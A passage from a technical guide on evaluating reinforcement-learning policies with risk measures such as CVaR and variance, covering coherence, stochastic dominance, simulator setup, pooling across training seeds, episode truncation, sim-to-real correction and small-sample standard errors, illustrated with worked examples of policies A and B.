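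Variance must also be computed on the return. Some training methods instead use the variance of the reward at each step, which can be very different from the variance of the return. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a maze in which each step along the safe path loses one point and reaching the goal earns a fixed reward. Nothing on that path is random, so the variance of the return is zero, but the variance of the step rewards is 10 when the goal is worth 10 points and about 36 when it is worth 20.

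### Coherence, and policies that are never worse

The usual theoretical argument for CVaR over variance is that CVaR is a coherent measure of risk. For costs, a measure is coherent if it has four properties:

- **Monotonicity:** if one policy never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a fixed amount to every cost adds the same amount to the risk.
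- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other factor.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of a total is at most the sum of the separate risks.

Majumdar and Pavone propose two more properties for risk measures in robotics. Policies with the same cost distribution should have the same risk, and when two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum should equal the sum of their risks. CVaR has all six properties, as do the mean and the worst case. VaR lacks only subadditivity. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the mean plus a multiple of the variance has just one of the six, but it is also translation invariant, because a fixed extra cost raises the mean by that amount and doesn't change the variance.

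The standard objection to variance is that it can violate monotonicity, because a controller that is never worse than another, and sometimes better, can still get a worse score. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely situations. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second has a lower variance only because its lowest cost is higher. But its mean plus variance is 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, while the first controller's is 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, so a robot that minimised this score would choose the second.

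This objection does not apply to policies with exactly equal means. If one policy's return is never below the other's and their means are equal, the returns must be equal with probability one, because a difference that is never negative can average zero only if it is almost always zero. Equal means also rule out a strict ranking by first-order stochastic dominance, a weaker condition under which, for every possible return, one policy is at least as likely as the other to exceed it. The difference between the means is the area between the curves of these probabilities, so policies with equal means can satisfy the condition only if their return distributions are identical. *Gaussian-Dirichlet Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning* (2017) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances, which first-order dominance cannot rank.

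In practice, however, evaluators compare policies whose means are similar but not equal, and the objection applies again. Suppose an improvement to B lets 1% of its episodes return 294 instead of 94. The new policy is never worse than the old one, its mean rises from 90 to 92, and its variance is 716. An evaluator who treated the means as tied and broke the tie by variance would reject the improvement. CVaR at 10% is 54 for both versions, and because CVaR is monotone, it cannot fall when a change never lowers a policy's return.

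When means differ, scores that combine the mean with the variance have a further problem: changing the units of reward can change which policy ranks higher. As Luo and colleagues note, multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c². Suppose the score is the mean minus 0.01 times the variance, and a version of A earns 10 extra points in every episode. This improved A scores 91 and B scores 87.0. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the robots' behaviour, but B then ranks higher, with 596 against 100. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this particular problem.

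CVaR can give inconsistent judgments when a robot reassesses risk during an episode. Suppose CVaR averages the worst two-thirds of outcomes (α = 2/3), and a situation is acceptable if its CVaR of cost is at most zero. An episode leads with equal probability to one of two situations. In the first, the cost is 20 with probability 1/3 and −20 otherwise. In the second, the cost is always zero. Both have a CVaR of zero, so both are acceptable. At the start of the episode, however, the worst two-thirds of outcomes are those with costs of 20 and zero, which average 5, so the same policy is unacceptable. Majumdar and Pavone describe this as a failure of time consistency and recommend other constructions for decisions made step by step. This problem does not affect the evaluation of a finished policy over complete episodes.

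### Second-order stochastic dominance

Sometimes one policy's CVaR of returns is at least as good as another's at every tail fraction α, so the comparison doesn't require choosing α. The first policy then has second-order stochastic dominance over the second. Under the older definition, a policy with return R is dominant if its average shortfall, E[max(t − R, 0)], is no larger than the other policy's for every target t. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that the two definitions are equivalent.

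If one policy has second-order dominance over another, everyone who prefers higher returns and dislikes risk will consider the first at least as good, however strongly they dislike risk. Second-order dominance can also separate policies with equal means, which first-order dominance cannot do. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) proposes it for comparing learned policies for this reason.

If two policies have the same mean, and one dominates the other, its variance is no higher. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, show this with a diagram that plots the expected shortfall against the target t. For a policy that always returned exactly its mean μ, the graph would be zero up to μ and then rise along the line t − μ. Any variation in returns lifts the curve above these two lines, and the variance is twice the area in between. For policy A the area is 450,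 so the variance is 900. Policies with the same mean have the same two lines, so the dominating policy, whose curve is nowhere higher, has no more area between its curve and the lines.

The reverse does not hold, because B has a lower variance than A but a larger average shortfall for every target between 14 and about 65. For a target of 60, A never falls short, while B falls short by 2.3 points on average. For a target of 90, A falls short by 15 points on average and B by 3.8. Neither policy dominates the other, since their average shortfall curves cross.

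Policy C dominates A, with a CVaR at least as good at every α and much better in the middle of the range. C has a lower variance than B (180 against 304) and a better CVaR at 10% (60 against 54), but it does not dominate B because the order of their CVaRs reverses above an α of 25%. At 50%, B has a CVaR of 86 and C has 84, so someone who cared about the worst half of episodes could reasonably choose B. When variance and CVaR at a single α both favor a policy, that is therefore weaker evidence than dominance.

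### Other measures

The table applies the main alternatives to A, B and the mirror image of B. Higher is better for the interquartile mean, the VaR and the CVaR, and lower is better for the others.

| Measure | A | B | Mirror image of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 900 | 304 | 304 |
| Standard semideviation | 21.2 | 17.0 | 3.9 |
| Absolute semideviation | 15 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Gini deviation | 15 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
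| Interquartile range | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile mean | 90 | 94 | 86 |
| VaR at 10% | 60 | 94 | 86 |
| Probability of a return below 50 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Probability of a return below 70 | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| CVaR at 10% | 60 | 54 | 86 |

Only CVaR and the probability of a return below 50 put A ahead of B.

**Value at risk.** VaR can get worse when a policy becomes safer. Suppose engineers changed B so that mishaps were twice as frequent but half as serious, with a return of 54 in 10% of episodes and 94 in the rest. The mean is still 90, and the new version has second-order dominance over the old one, but its VaR at 10% falls from 94 to 54. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show in general that VaR is consistent with first-order dominance but not with second-order dominance.

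**Failure probability** is the share of episodes with a return below a threshold. It is easy to explain, and Majumdar and Pavone consider it suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision. However, it ignores how serious each failure is, and its result can depend on the threshold, just as CVaR's depends on α. B fails more often than A if failure means a return below 50, but far less often if it means a return below 70. If a collision is the only harm that matters and all collisions are equally bad, failure probability is the better choice, because CVaR would add only the need to choose α.

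The standard semideviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, with returns above the mean counted as zero. It answers the objection that variance penalises unusually high returns, since B scores 17.0 and its mirror image 3.9. The absolute semideviation averages the shortfalls without squaring them. The average shortfall below the mean always equals the average excess above it, so this measure can't distinguish B from its mirror image, and both score 3.8. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that subtracting either semideviation from the mean never ranks a dominated policy above one that dominates it if the semideviation has a weight of at most one, but larger weights don't carry this guarantee.

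**Gini deviation** is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent episodes. It scales with the rewards, so changing their units cannot alter a ranking that combines it with the mean. Luo and colleagues used it to train policies in several simulated tasks. In one, a spacecraft had to land, and landing on the right-hand side of the pad added a large random bonus or penalty that averaged zero. Their method learned to land, mostly on the left, while four methods that penalised variance did not learn to land reliably. This result is about training and doesn't show that Gini deviation is a better test of a finished policy. Between A and B, it is less sensitive to rare failures than the standard deviation, because B's Gini deviation is about a quarter of A's while its standard deviation is more than half of A's.

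The Gini deviation is also directly related to CVaR. It equals twice the integral, over all tail fractions α from 0 to 1, of α times the gap between the mean and the CVaR at α. It therefore doesn't require choosing a tail fraction, but it gives the most weight to the largest fractions, so it is poorly suited to an evaluator concerned with the worst 5% of outcomes.

**Interquartile range and interquartile mean.** The interquartile range, which Chan and colleagues reported beside CVaR, is zero for B because all of B's returns between the 25th and 75th percentiles are 94. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results. Researchers often use it to summarise scores across tasks and training runs, where a few extreme values could dominate an ordinary average. For the episodes of a single policy, it discards the worst quarter, which includes all of B's failures. B therefore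 scores 4 points higher than A, and its score would stay at 94 however severe those failures were.

### Equal variance and unequal tails in spacecraft inspection

Variance can miss a lot outside invented examples too, as a planning problem from spaceflight shows. In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Abdin (2026) trained policies to choose which satellites a spacecraft should inspect. Each simulated mission has five satellites and 25 days. Inspecting a satellite earns between 1 and 4 points. Some satellites are in a high-risk state, perhaps because they are tumbling, and inspecting one has an 85% chance of earning 2.5 extra points and a 15% chance of losing 8 points.

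At each decision, the learned policies maximised the predicted mean return minus a multiple of the return's predicted variance. Because the problem is small, Abdin could also try every possible order of visits and calculate the highest mean return attainable at each level of variance. The table compares two learned policies with the optimal policies that have nearly the same variance. A mission loss is a total return below zero.

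| Policy | Mean return | Variance | VaR at 10% | Probability of a mission loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, moderate risk aversion | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| Optimal at similar variance | about 8.2 | 28.3 | −2.20 | 14.2% |
| Learned, strong risk aversion | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |
| Optimal at similar variance | about 7.1 | 20.5 | −2.49 | 11.6% |

In each pair, the variances are almost equal and the optimal policy's mean is about 0.4 higher, so an evaluator who saw only the mean and variance would choose it. But the optimal policy also loses about four more missions in every hundred, and its 10th-percentile return is clearly worse.

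Abdin's explanation is that the variance over all missions has two parts: the uncertainty within a given mission, which comes mainly from high-risk inspections, and the difference in average return between easy and hard missions. The optimal policies minimise the total, which they can do partly by evening out the averages between missions. The learned policies penalise the uncertainty that remains at each decision, which comes mostly from possible failures. An evaluation that draws a new random layout for every episode also mixes these two parts.

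Variance had some use here. As Abdin raised the penalty on it from zero to its highest setting, the variance of the learned policies' returns fell from 42.3 to 20.2, and the probability of a mission loss fell from 12.9% to 7.5%. The two fell together because only failed high-risk inspections could produce a negative return. The mean return also fell by about a quarter. Abdin proposes that an operator first decide what probability of loss is tolerable and then pick the penalty that achieves it. The operator would thus use variance to control training and the tail of the returns to judge whether the policy is acceptable.

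This evidence is limited because the results for the learned policies are averages over three training runs, tested on the same 4,000 missions, and the means within each pair are close but not equal. Abdin reports the cutoff for the worst tenth of outcomes, not the average within it, so the CVaR of these policies is unknown.

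## Setting up the simulated episodes

A policy's outcome distribution depends partly on how the evaluator runs the simulator and what they count as an outcome. Changing one of these choices can reverse the ranking of the same policies.

### Which sources of variation to include

Which sources of randomness to include depends on whether the evaluator is judging one finished policy or the method that trained it.

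| Source of variation | Judging one finished policy | Judging a training method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situation | Vary as in real use | Vary as in real use |
| Randomness in the environment | Vary as in real use | Vary as in real use |
| The policy's random actions | Vary if the deployed policy has them | Vary if the deployed policies have them |
| Training seed | Keep fixed | Vary |

Chan and colleagues judge a training method by calculating CVaR over the final performance of all its training runs, which gives the expected performance of the worst runs. They recommend that researchers report the number of episodes, the environment parameters and the random seeds, and keep such settings the same for every algorithm they compare.

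Extra episodes cannot replace extra training runs. If a method produces a bad policy in 10% of runs, a study with three seeds has only a 27% chance of including at least one, whether it runs each policy for 100 episodes or 100,000.

Starting situations should occur as often in the simulator as they do in real use. Suppose policy B drops its load whenever the floor is wet, and 5% of its real deliveries involve a wet floor. Its CVaR at 10% is then 54, as before. A simulator with wet floors in 10% of episodes would give 14, and one with wet floors in 1% would give 86. Evaluators sometimes make hard conditions more common on purpose, but they must reweight the results. Running two policies under the same random conditions makes the comparison more precise but does not correct a wrong frequency.

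Many learned policies assign probabilities to actions and sample from them during training. An evaluator can keep sampling or make the policy deterministic, for example by always taking the average action, as Tetteh and Fleming did. The choice can affect the tail, so an evaluator should test whichever version will be deployed. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained policies 30 times on a small problem with two situations and two actions. The policies had an average cost CVaR of 0.81 at α = 10% with the randomness kept from training, and 0.73 when the action rated best was always taken.

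### Pooling training runs or averaging them

Suppose half of a method's training seeds produce policies with a cost of 0 in every episode, and the other half produce policies with a cost of 50 in every episode. Each policy's CVaR equals its constant cost, so the average CVaR is 25. If the evaluator instead pools all the episodes, half of them have a cost of 50, and the CVaR at 10% is 50. The average variance within a seed is 0 because each policy's cost is constant, but every pooled cost is 25 away from the pooled mean, so the pooled variance is 25² = 625.

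When each policy contributes the same number of episodes, the CVaR of the pooled costs is at least the average of the policies' separate CVaRs. Taking the highest-cost tenth of each policy's episodes is one way to select a tenth of all the episodes. The pooled CVaR uses the highest-cost tenth overall, so its average cost must be at least as high. The two values are equal only if a single threshold can separate the highest-cost tenth of every policy's episodes from the rest. For returns, where the worst episodes are the lowest, pooling can only lower the CVaR or leave it unchanged.

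Even policies with the same mean can show this gap. Suppose a method produces policy A from half of its seeds and policy B from the other half. Of the pooled episodes, 2.5% are B's failures, which return 14, and 25% are A's poor episodes, which return 60. The worst tenth contains all of B's failures and some of A's poor episodes, so the CVaR at 10% is (0.025 × 14 + 0.075 × 60) / 0.10 = 48.5. This is worse than either policy's own CVaR because A's poor episodes replace the ordinary episodes that made up half of B's tail.

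| Calculation | Seeds that cost 0 or 50 | Seeds that produce A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the policies' CVaRs | 25 | 57 |
| CVaR of the pooled episodes | 50 | 48.5 |
| CVaR of the policies' means | 50 | 90 |
| Average of the policies' variances | 0 | 602 |
| Variance of the pooled episodes | 625 | 602 |

*All CVaRs are at 10%. The middle column contains costs and the last column contains returns.*

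The pooled variance equals the average variance within the policies plus the variance of their means. A and B have the same mean, so pooling them leaves the variance at 602, but the CVaR falls from 57 to 48.5. A CVaR calculated over the means of the training runs would be 90 and would not reflect any of the risk.

In *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) call the gap between the pooled and averaged CVaR the sample-risk premium. They study one-off decisions based on past data, such as how much stock a shop should order. A different sample of data can lead to a different decision, much as a different training seed leads to a different policy.

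One of their examples has a premium even though no decision is a mistake. One option always costs 1. The other costs 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. At α = 50%, both have a CVaR of 1, the lowest available. A decision rule picks the constant option if the variable option cost 2 in the first past observation, which has probability 1/4, and picks the variable option otherwise. Over many repetitions, each with new data, the rule costs 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 4/16 and 0 with probability 9/16. The worst half of these costs averages 1.25, so the premium is 0.25.

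Besbes and Rieger also measured how much the premium contributes to the excess risk of a standard rule, which chooses the decision with the lowest CVaR in the available data. The excess risk is the difference between the rule's pooled CVaR and the lowest CVaR that someone who knew the true probabilities could achieve. In their numerical examples, the premium made up about 74% to 97% of the excess risk, so an analyst who averaged the separate CVaRs would have missed most of it. In a stock-ordering problem, the premium's share rose from 76% with 110 past observations to 95% with 1,630, although the excess risk itself shrank by about 70%.

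These percentages are shares of the excess risk, not of the whole CVaR. They come from decisions about a single number and do not show how large the premium would be for policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the inequality holds for any collection of policies.

Pooling episodes across seeds is appropriate if every user will train a new policy, because the pooled episodes then represent what users as a group will experience. A company that trains one policy and installs it on all its robots needs the CVaR of that policy, and results from other seeds matter little. The average of the CVaRs describes how risky a policy from this method is on average, which is useful for research but understates the risk across all users. Tetteh and Fleming averaged the CVaRs of their training runs, so pooling the episodes would have given equal or higher tail costs.

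The same mistake is possible with starting situations. If B returns 94 on every dry floor and 14 on every wet one, its CVaR is also 94 on dry floors and 14 on wet ones. Averaging these, weighted by how often each floor occurs, gives 90, which is B's mean return. The evaluator has to combine the episodes from both kinds of floor before selecting the worst tenth.

### What counts as one outcome

For most tasks, the natural outcome to measure is the total cost over a whole episode. Some studies use the cost of single steps instead, and this choice can change how policies compare. Suppose each episode has 100 steps. One policy incurs a cost of 1 on exactly five steps of every episode. Another incurs no cost in 95% of its episodes and a cost of 1 on every step in the remaining 5%. Under either policy, a randomly chosen step has a cost of 1 with probability 5%, so the CVaR of step costs at 10%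 is 0.5. For episode totals, the CVaR at 10% is 5 for the first policy and 50 for the second.

Wang and colleagues use the step-level version, which they call long-run CVaR, to describe the cost of a typical operating period once a system has settled into a steady pattern. They point out that it cannot distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them. It would therefore be a poor choice for a robot that can survive one collision but not ten in a row. It suits a system that runs continuously, such as an energy store, if its operator cares about how often costly periods occur and how costly they are.

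Pooling also changes the CVaR within a continuous run. In a simulated energy store, Wang and colleagues found a policy that repeated a cycle of three storage levels. The CVaR at 10% was 18.41 when they combined the costs from all three levels, but the average of the levels' separate CVaRs was 13.66.

An outcome can also cover too much, as when several episodes are averaged into one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up objects. For one of their policies, they averaged five real trials with each object and treated the average as a single result. This works for estimating the mean, which was their goal, but it would distort a tail measure. With single episodes as outcomes, the CVaR at 10% is 60 for policy A and 54 for policy B. If an evaluator instead averaged independent episodes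 in groups of five, it would be 68.3 for A and 74.2 for B. The ranking reverses because B's failures are rare, so each one is usually averaged with four good episodes.

With discounting, late failures barely affect the return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step 500 counts for about 0.7% of its value. If B drops its load and loses 80 points, its discounted return falls by about 72 points when the drop happens at step 10, but by only half a point when it happens at step 500. Unless an early accident is worse than a late one, the evaluator should use the undiscounted total.

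### Time limits, early endings and clipped rewards

A time limit can determine how bad the worst episodes look. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses a maze in which each step normally loses one point, reaching the goal earns ten, and an episode ends after at most 100 steps. A policy that gets stuck therefore loses 100 points, unless it enters a special cell with a random reward. If it gets stuck in a tenth of its episodes, its CVaR at 10% is −100. Raising the limit to 200 steps would change the CVaR to −200, although the policy would be just as likely to get stuck.

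The limit on episode length affects how many episodes fail. If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing at each step, it crashes in about 1% of episodes with 100 steps and 9.5% of episodes with 1,000 steps. At α = 10%, where the tail is the worst 10% of episodes, crashes make up a tenth of the tail in the short episodes and nearly all of it in the long ones. An episode should therefore last as long as the real task, such as one delivery or one working day.

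Ending an episode when a robot fails can make the failure look better than it was. Suppose a running robot receives a penalty of 1 at every step on which it is too fast. If it speeds throughout an episode of 1,000 steps, its total penalty is 1,000. If it falls after 40 steps and the episode ends, its total is 40, so falling appears to have made it safer. When rewards are positive at every step, falling early makes the robot look worse, because it misses the later rewards. Evaluators can add a penalty for the fall itself, or report falls separately and compare total penalties only alongside them.

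Some training programs clip rewards, replacing any reward above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1, so that extreme values don't destabilise learning. Using the same clipped rewards for evaluation can hide large losses. Suppose B loses its 80 points in a single step when it drops the load, and all its other rewards are already between −1 and 1. Clipping reduces that loss to 1, so the bad episodes return 93 instead of 14. B's CVaR at 10% rises from 54 to 93.5, and its variance falls from 304 to about 0.05. Evaluators should calculate returns from the original rewards, even if training used clipped ones.

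### Tasks in which caution is hard to recognise

Even a correctly calculated CVaR or variance may not show whether a policy is cautious if the task does not require a choice between safe and risky behaviour. For this reason, Luo and Delage left Ant and HalfCheetah out of their experiments, although earlier work had modified these locomotion tasks to test risk-averse policies. They observed that the robots can move both forward and backward, and that policies may earn high returns while wandering near the starting point. A good CVaR might then result from a loophole in the reward rather than from the policy choosing a safer way to run.

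Luo and Delage chose tasks in which the cautious behaviour is easy to identify. In one, a cart has to balance a pole for up to 300 steps and earns a point for each. Each step to the right of a line also adds a random reward with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. A policy that balances the pole on the left for the whole episode always returns 300. One that stays on the right has the same mean return, but its CVaR at 20% is about 58. Along with each policy's mean return and CVaR, they reported how often it stayed on the safe side, so readers can see whether a better CVaR came from avoiding the risk.

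Evaluators can apply the same check to other tasks by recording what the robot did in its best and worst episodes, such as how far it travelled or which route it took. The warning about Ant and HalfCheetah concerns versions that test risk through the return. It may not apply to the versions Tetteh and Fleming used, where speeding incurs a separate cost, but recording distance travelled would be useful there too.

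### Events that the simulator cannot produce

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a way to decide where extra simulation is most useful, warns that a short pilot study can miss a rare outcome with serious consequences. Running more episodes makes this less likely, provided the simulator can produce the outcome. Policy B has a 36% chance of showing no failures in 20 episodes, but only a 0.6% chance in 100.

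Running more episodes does not reveal a failure if the simulator omits the conditions that cause it. If B fails only on wet floors and every simulated floor is dry, B returns 94 in every episode, so even after a million episodes its estimated CVaR is 94 and its estimated variance is zero. A confidence bound calculated from these episodes would be very tight, but it would apply only to dry floors.

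Such an omission affects CVaR much more than the mean. Leaving out wet floors raises B's mean by 4 points, from 90 to 94, and its CVaR at 10% by 40 points, from 54 to 94. *Tail-Influence Sampling* explains that when all the returns below the maximum fit within the tail, CVaR changes in exact proportion to the mean. At α = 10%, it changes ten times as much. A simulator that predicts average performance well may therefore still measure the tail poorly.

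The simulator may also omit events less obvious than a wet floor. Badithela and colleagues list lighting, surface textures, friction and contact physics among the ways simulators differ from reality. They adjusted the simulated lighting until their policies performed as well as possible. This was reasonable in their study because they also used real trials to correct the simulator's errors, but in a simulation-only evaluation it could remove failures caused by poor lighting.

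Before running any episodes, an evaluator can list the accidents that could happen in real use and check whether the simulator can produce each one. If it can't produce a serious accident, the evaluator should say so beside the CVaR. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) instead trains policies in a deliberately optimistic simulator, then uses data from the environment where they will be used to test whether they stay within a cost limit. A larger gap between the two environments reduces the safety margin a policy is guaranteed to have and may increase the amount of data its test needs. No amount of data can certify a policy that is over the limit. The experiments used a second simulator in place of the real world, so they do not show how large the gap would be for a physical robot.

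### What a few real trials can add

Real trials are expensive, so several methods combine a small number of them with many simulated episodes. Badithela and colleagues run some trials in matched pairs, with the same object in the same position in reality and in simulation. They estimate the real mean as

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

where the first average covers all the simulations and the second covers only the pairs. The second term corrects the simulator's average error. The method helps only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real scores themselves.

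One test of combining real and simulated trials used a robot arm and about 120 real objects. With 60 matched pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval for one policy's mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Getting the same precision without the simulator would have required over 25% more real trials. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 here. In another test it was about −0.05, and the simulations gave no benefit.

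Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, construct a confidence interval for the real mean without matched pairs. For each possible value of the mean, their method places an imaginary bet against that value before each real trial. If the value is correct, the bets gain nothing on average, and there is at most a 5% chance that the stake will ever grow twentyfold. The method rejects any value for which the stake grows twentyfold, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. The method uses a collection of simulators to choose the bets but settles them only with real outcomes, so poor simulators can widen the interval but can't invalidate it. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those from other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

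Both methods estimate the mean rather than the tail, and so does *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), an earlier version of the betting approach. They can also estimate failure probability, which is the mean of a score that is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. But a confidence interval for the mean return or the failure probability is not a confidence interval for CVaR. Vincent and colleagues instead assume a maximum error for the simulator and widen their bounds to allow for it.

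An evaluator could use the minimisation formula for CVaR to adapt methods designed for means. For any threshold t, the CVaR of costs is at most t plus 1/α times the average excess over t. If costs have a known maximum, the evaluator could choose t in advance, use one of these methods to find an upper bound on the average excess, and from that calculate an upper bound on CVaR. Dividing by α magnifies any uncertainty in the average excess. At α = 10%, an uncertainty of 0.05 in the average excess becomes 0.5 in the CVaR, which is half the range if costs run from 0 to 1. Rare accidents may also be absent from the real trials. An accident with a 1% probability per trial has a 55% chance of not occurring in 60 trials.

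## Calculating both measures from a limited number of episodes

After running n episodes of a fixed policy, an evaluator can estimate its CVaR and variance from the n returns or costs. The calculations are short, but with 20 or even 100 episodes the estimates can be far from the true values. The usual methods of expressing uncertainty can also fail, and they are worst when the sample contains no bad episodes.

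### The two calculations

To estimate the variance, one first calculates the average return m of the n episodes, and then

s² = Σ (Rᵢ − m)² / (n − 1)

where the sum runs over all the episodes. Dividing by n would give too small a result on average, because the returns lie closer to their own average than to the policy's true mean. For 20 episodes of policy B, it would give 288.8 on average instead of 304. Dividing by n − 1 corrects this exactly, but the square root of the result is still too small on average. Over many sets of 20 episodes, B's estimated standard deviation averages 13.7, compared with a true value of 17.4.

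The CVaR estimate is the average cost of the worst αn of n episodes. With 100 episodes and α = 10%, this tail contains ten episodes. If αn isn't a whole number, the least costly episode in the tail gets a fractional weight. For example, with 25 episodes and α = 10%, the tail contains 2.5 episodes. If the three highest costs are 50, 40 and 30, the estimate is (50 + 40 + 0.5 × 30) / 2.5 = 42.

Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, use a formula that gives the fractional weight automatically. In the notation used here, it is

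estimated CVaR = v + Σ max(Cᵢ − v, 0) / (αn)

where v is the VaR of the sample. In the example v is 30, the third-highest cost, and the formula gives 30 + (20 + 10) / 2.5 = 42. For returns, it becomes v − Σ max(v − Rᵢ, 0) / (αn).

Other published formulas can give different estimates in small samples. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, average all costs at or above the sample VaR, which gives 40 in this example. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, add up only the two whole episodes that fit in the tail but divide by 2.5, which gives 36. Both papers assume continuous distributions. The differences become negligible as n grows, but with few episodes an evaluator should check which formula a program uses and how it treats ties.

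### Standard errors

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over many repeated sets of n episodes. For the mean it is σ/√n, which for 100 episodes of policy B is about 1.7. For the CVaR of costs, the standard error in large samples is

√( Var[max(C − VaR, 0)] / (α²n) )

and for returns the quantity inside the brackets is max(VaR − R, 0).

The formula follows from a step in the proof by Prashanth and colleagues. They write the estimated CVaR as the true VaR, plus 1/α times the average excess over it, plus a small remainder from estimating the VaR. Without the remainder, the only random part is the average of n independent excesses. Its variance is the variance of one excess divided by n, and multiplying the average by 1/α multiplies that variance by 1/α². *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves that estimates from sorting and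 from the minimisation formula have the same normal distribution in large samples, so the standard error applies to both.

For a continuous distribution, the same standard error can also be written as

√( [S² + (1 − α)(CVaR − VaR)²] / (αn) )

where S² is the variance of the costs within the tail. This form separates two sources of error. Costs within the tail differ from each other, and the number of episodes that land in the tail also varies by chance. A tempting shortcut is to take the standard deviation of the ten worst episodes and divide it by √10, as if they were an ordinary sample. This leaves out the second source of error, and for normally distributed outcomes it makes the standard error about a third too small.

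The table compares the standard error of CVaR with that of the mean. It also shows how many times more episodes CVaR needs for the same precision. The exponential distribution, in which most costs are small and a few are several times the average, represents a heavier tail.

| Tail fraction α | Tail observations in 100 episodes | Normal: ratio of standard errors | Normal: episodes needed | Exponential: ratio of standard errors | Exponential: episodes needed |
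|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.9 | 3.7 times | 4.4 | 19 times |
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 6 times | 6.2 | 39 times |
| 1% | 1 | 4.6 | 21 times | 14.1 | 199 times |

A heavier tail makes CVaR harder to estimate because the costs in it are more spread out and lie further beyond the VaR. A few rare episodes then contribute much of the average, and whether a sample includes them depends largely on chance. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) finds that expected shortfall is much more sensitive to heavy tails than VaR.

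The standard error formula fails for many heavy-tailed distributions. Troop and colleagues point out that the usual large-sample confidence intervals require a finite variance, which these distributions don't have. The total cost of an episode with a time limit and a maximum cost per step always has a finite variance. But if the worst possible episode is far worse than anything in the sample, the estimated standard error can still be much too small.

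Prashanth and colleagues propose an estimator for heavy-tailed costs that discards costs above a limit, which rises as more data arrive. This prevents one very large cost from dominating the estimate, but setting the limit requires knowing in advance how heavy the tail can be. Discarding the highest costs may also remove the rare accidents an evaluator is looking for.

The second form of the standard error can be applied to published results. In the hazard experiment by Tetteh and Fleming, the policy for two hazards had a CVaR of 116.2 and exceeded the budget of 25 in six of 100 episodes. Its VaR at 10% was therefore at most 25, so its CVaR was at least 91.2 above its VaR. Even if the costs within the tail had not varied, the estimated standard error would be at least 91.2 × √(0.9/10), or about 27. Tetteh and Fleming list the ten-episode tail as a limitation of their study.

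### The precision of the sample variance

The precision of the sample variance depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from outcomes far from the mean:

κ = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 1, the lowest possible value, for policy A. For policy B it is about 18, because the fourth power gives enormous weight to returns that lie 76 below the mean. The standard error of the sample variance is

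σ² × √( [κ − (n − 3)/(n − 1)] / n )

which is close to σ² × √((κ − 1)/n) unless n is small. With 100 episodes it is about 14% of the true variance for normal outcomes and 41% for policy B.

| | A: true value | A: standard error | B: true value | B: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 3.0 | 90 | 1.7 |
| Variance | 900 | 13 | 304 | 126 |
| CVaR at 10% | 60 | almost 0 | 54 | 17 |

*Standard errors are for 100 episodes.*

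B needs far more episodes than A for estimating CVaR and variance, even though it needs fewer for estimating the mean. A's CVaR is easy to estimate because half of its episodes return 60, so the ten worst of 100 are practically certain to all return 60. For B, the standard error of CVaR is ten times that of the mean, and reducing it to 5 would take about 1,200 episodes.

### Twenty episodes of policy B

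With 20 episodes and α = 10%, the tail consists of the two worst episodes. For policy B, the number of failures in the sample determines every estimate.

| Failures in 20 episodes | Probability | Average return | Sample variance | Estimated CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| 1 | 37.7% | 90 | 320 | 54 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 86 | 606 | 14 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 82 | 859 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 78 | 1,078 | 14 |

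*More than four failures occur in about 0.3% of samples.*

In more than a third of 20-episode samples, B never fails. It then appears to return 94 every time, with zero variance and a CVaR of 94. Variance can't serve as a check on CVaR here, because both are estimated from the same sample, which contains no failures. An evaluator can't tell from the sample that anything is wrong, and could easily become more confident after seeing 20 identical good results.

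For policy A, 20 episodes are almost always enough to find the CVaR. The estimate is 60 unless fewer than two episodes return 60, which happens in about one in 50,000 samples of 20 episodes.

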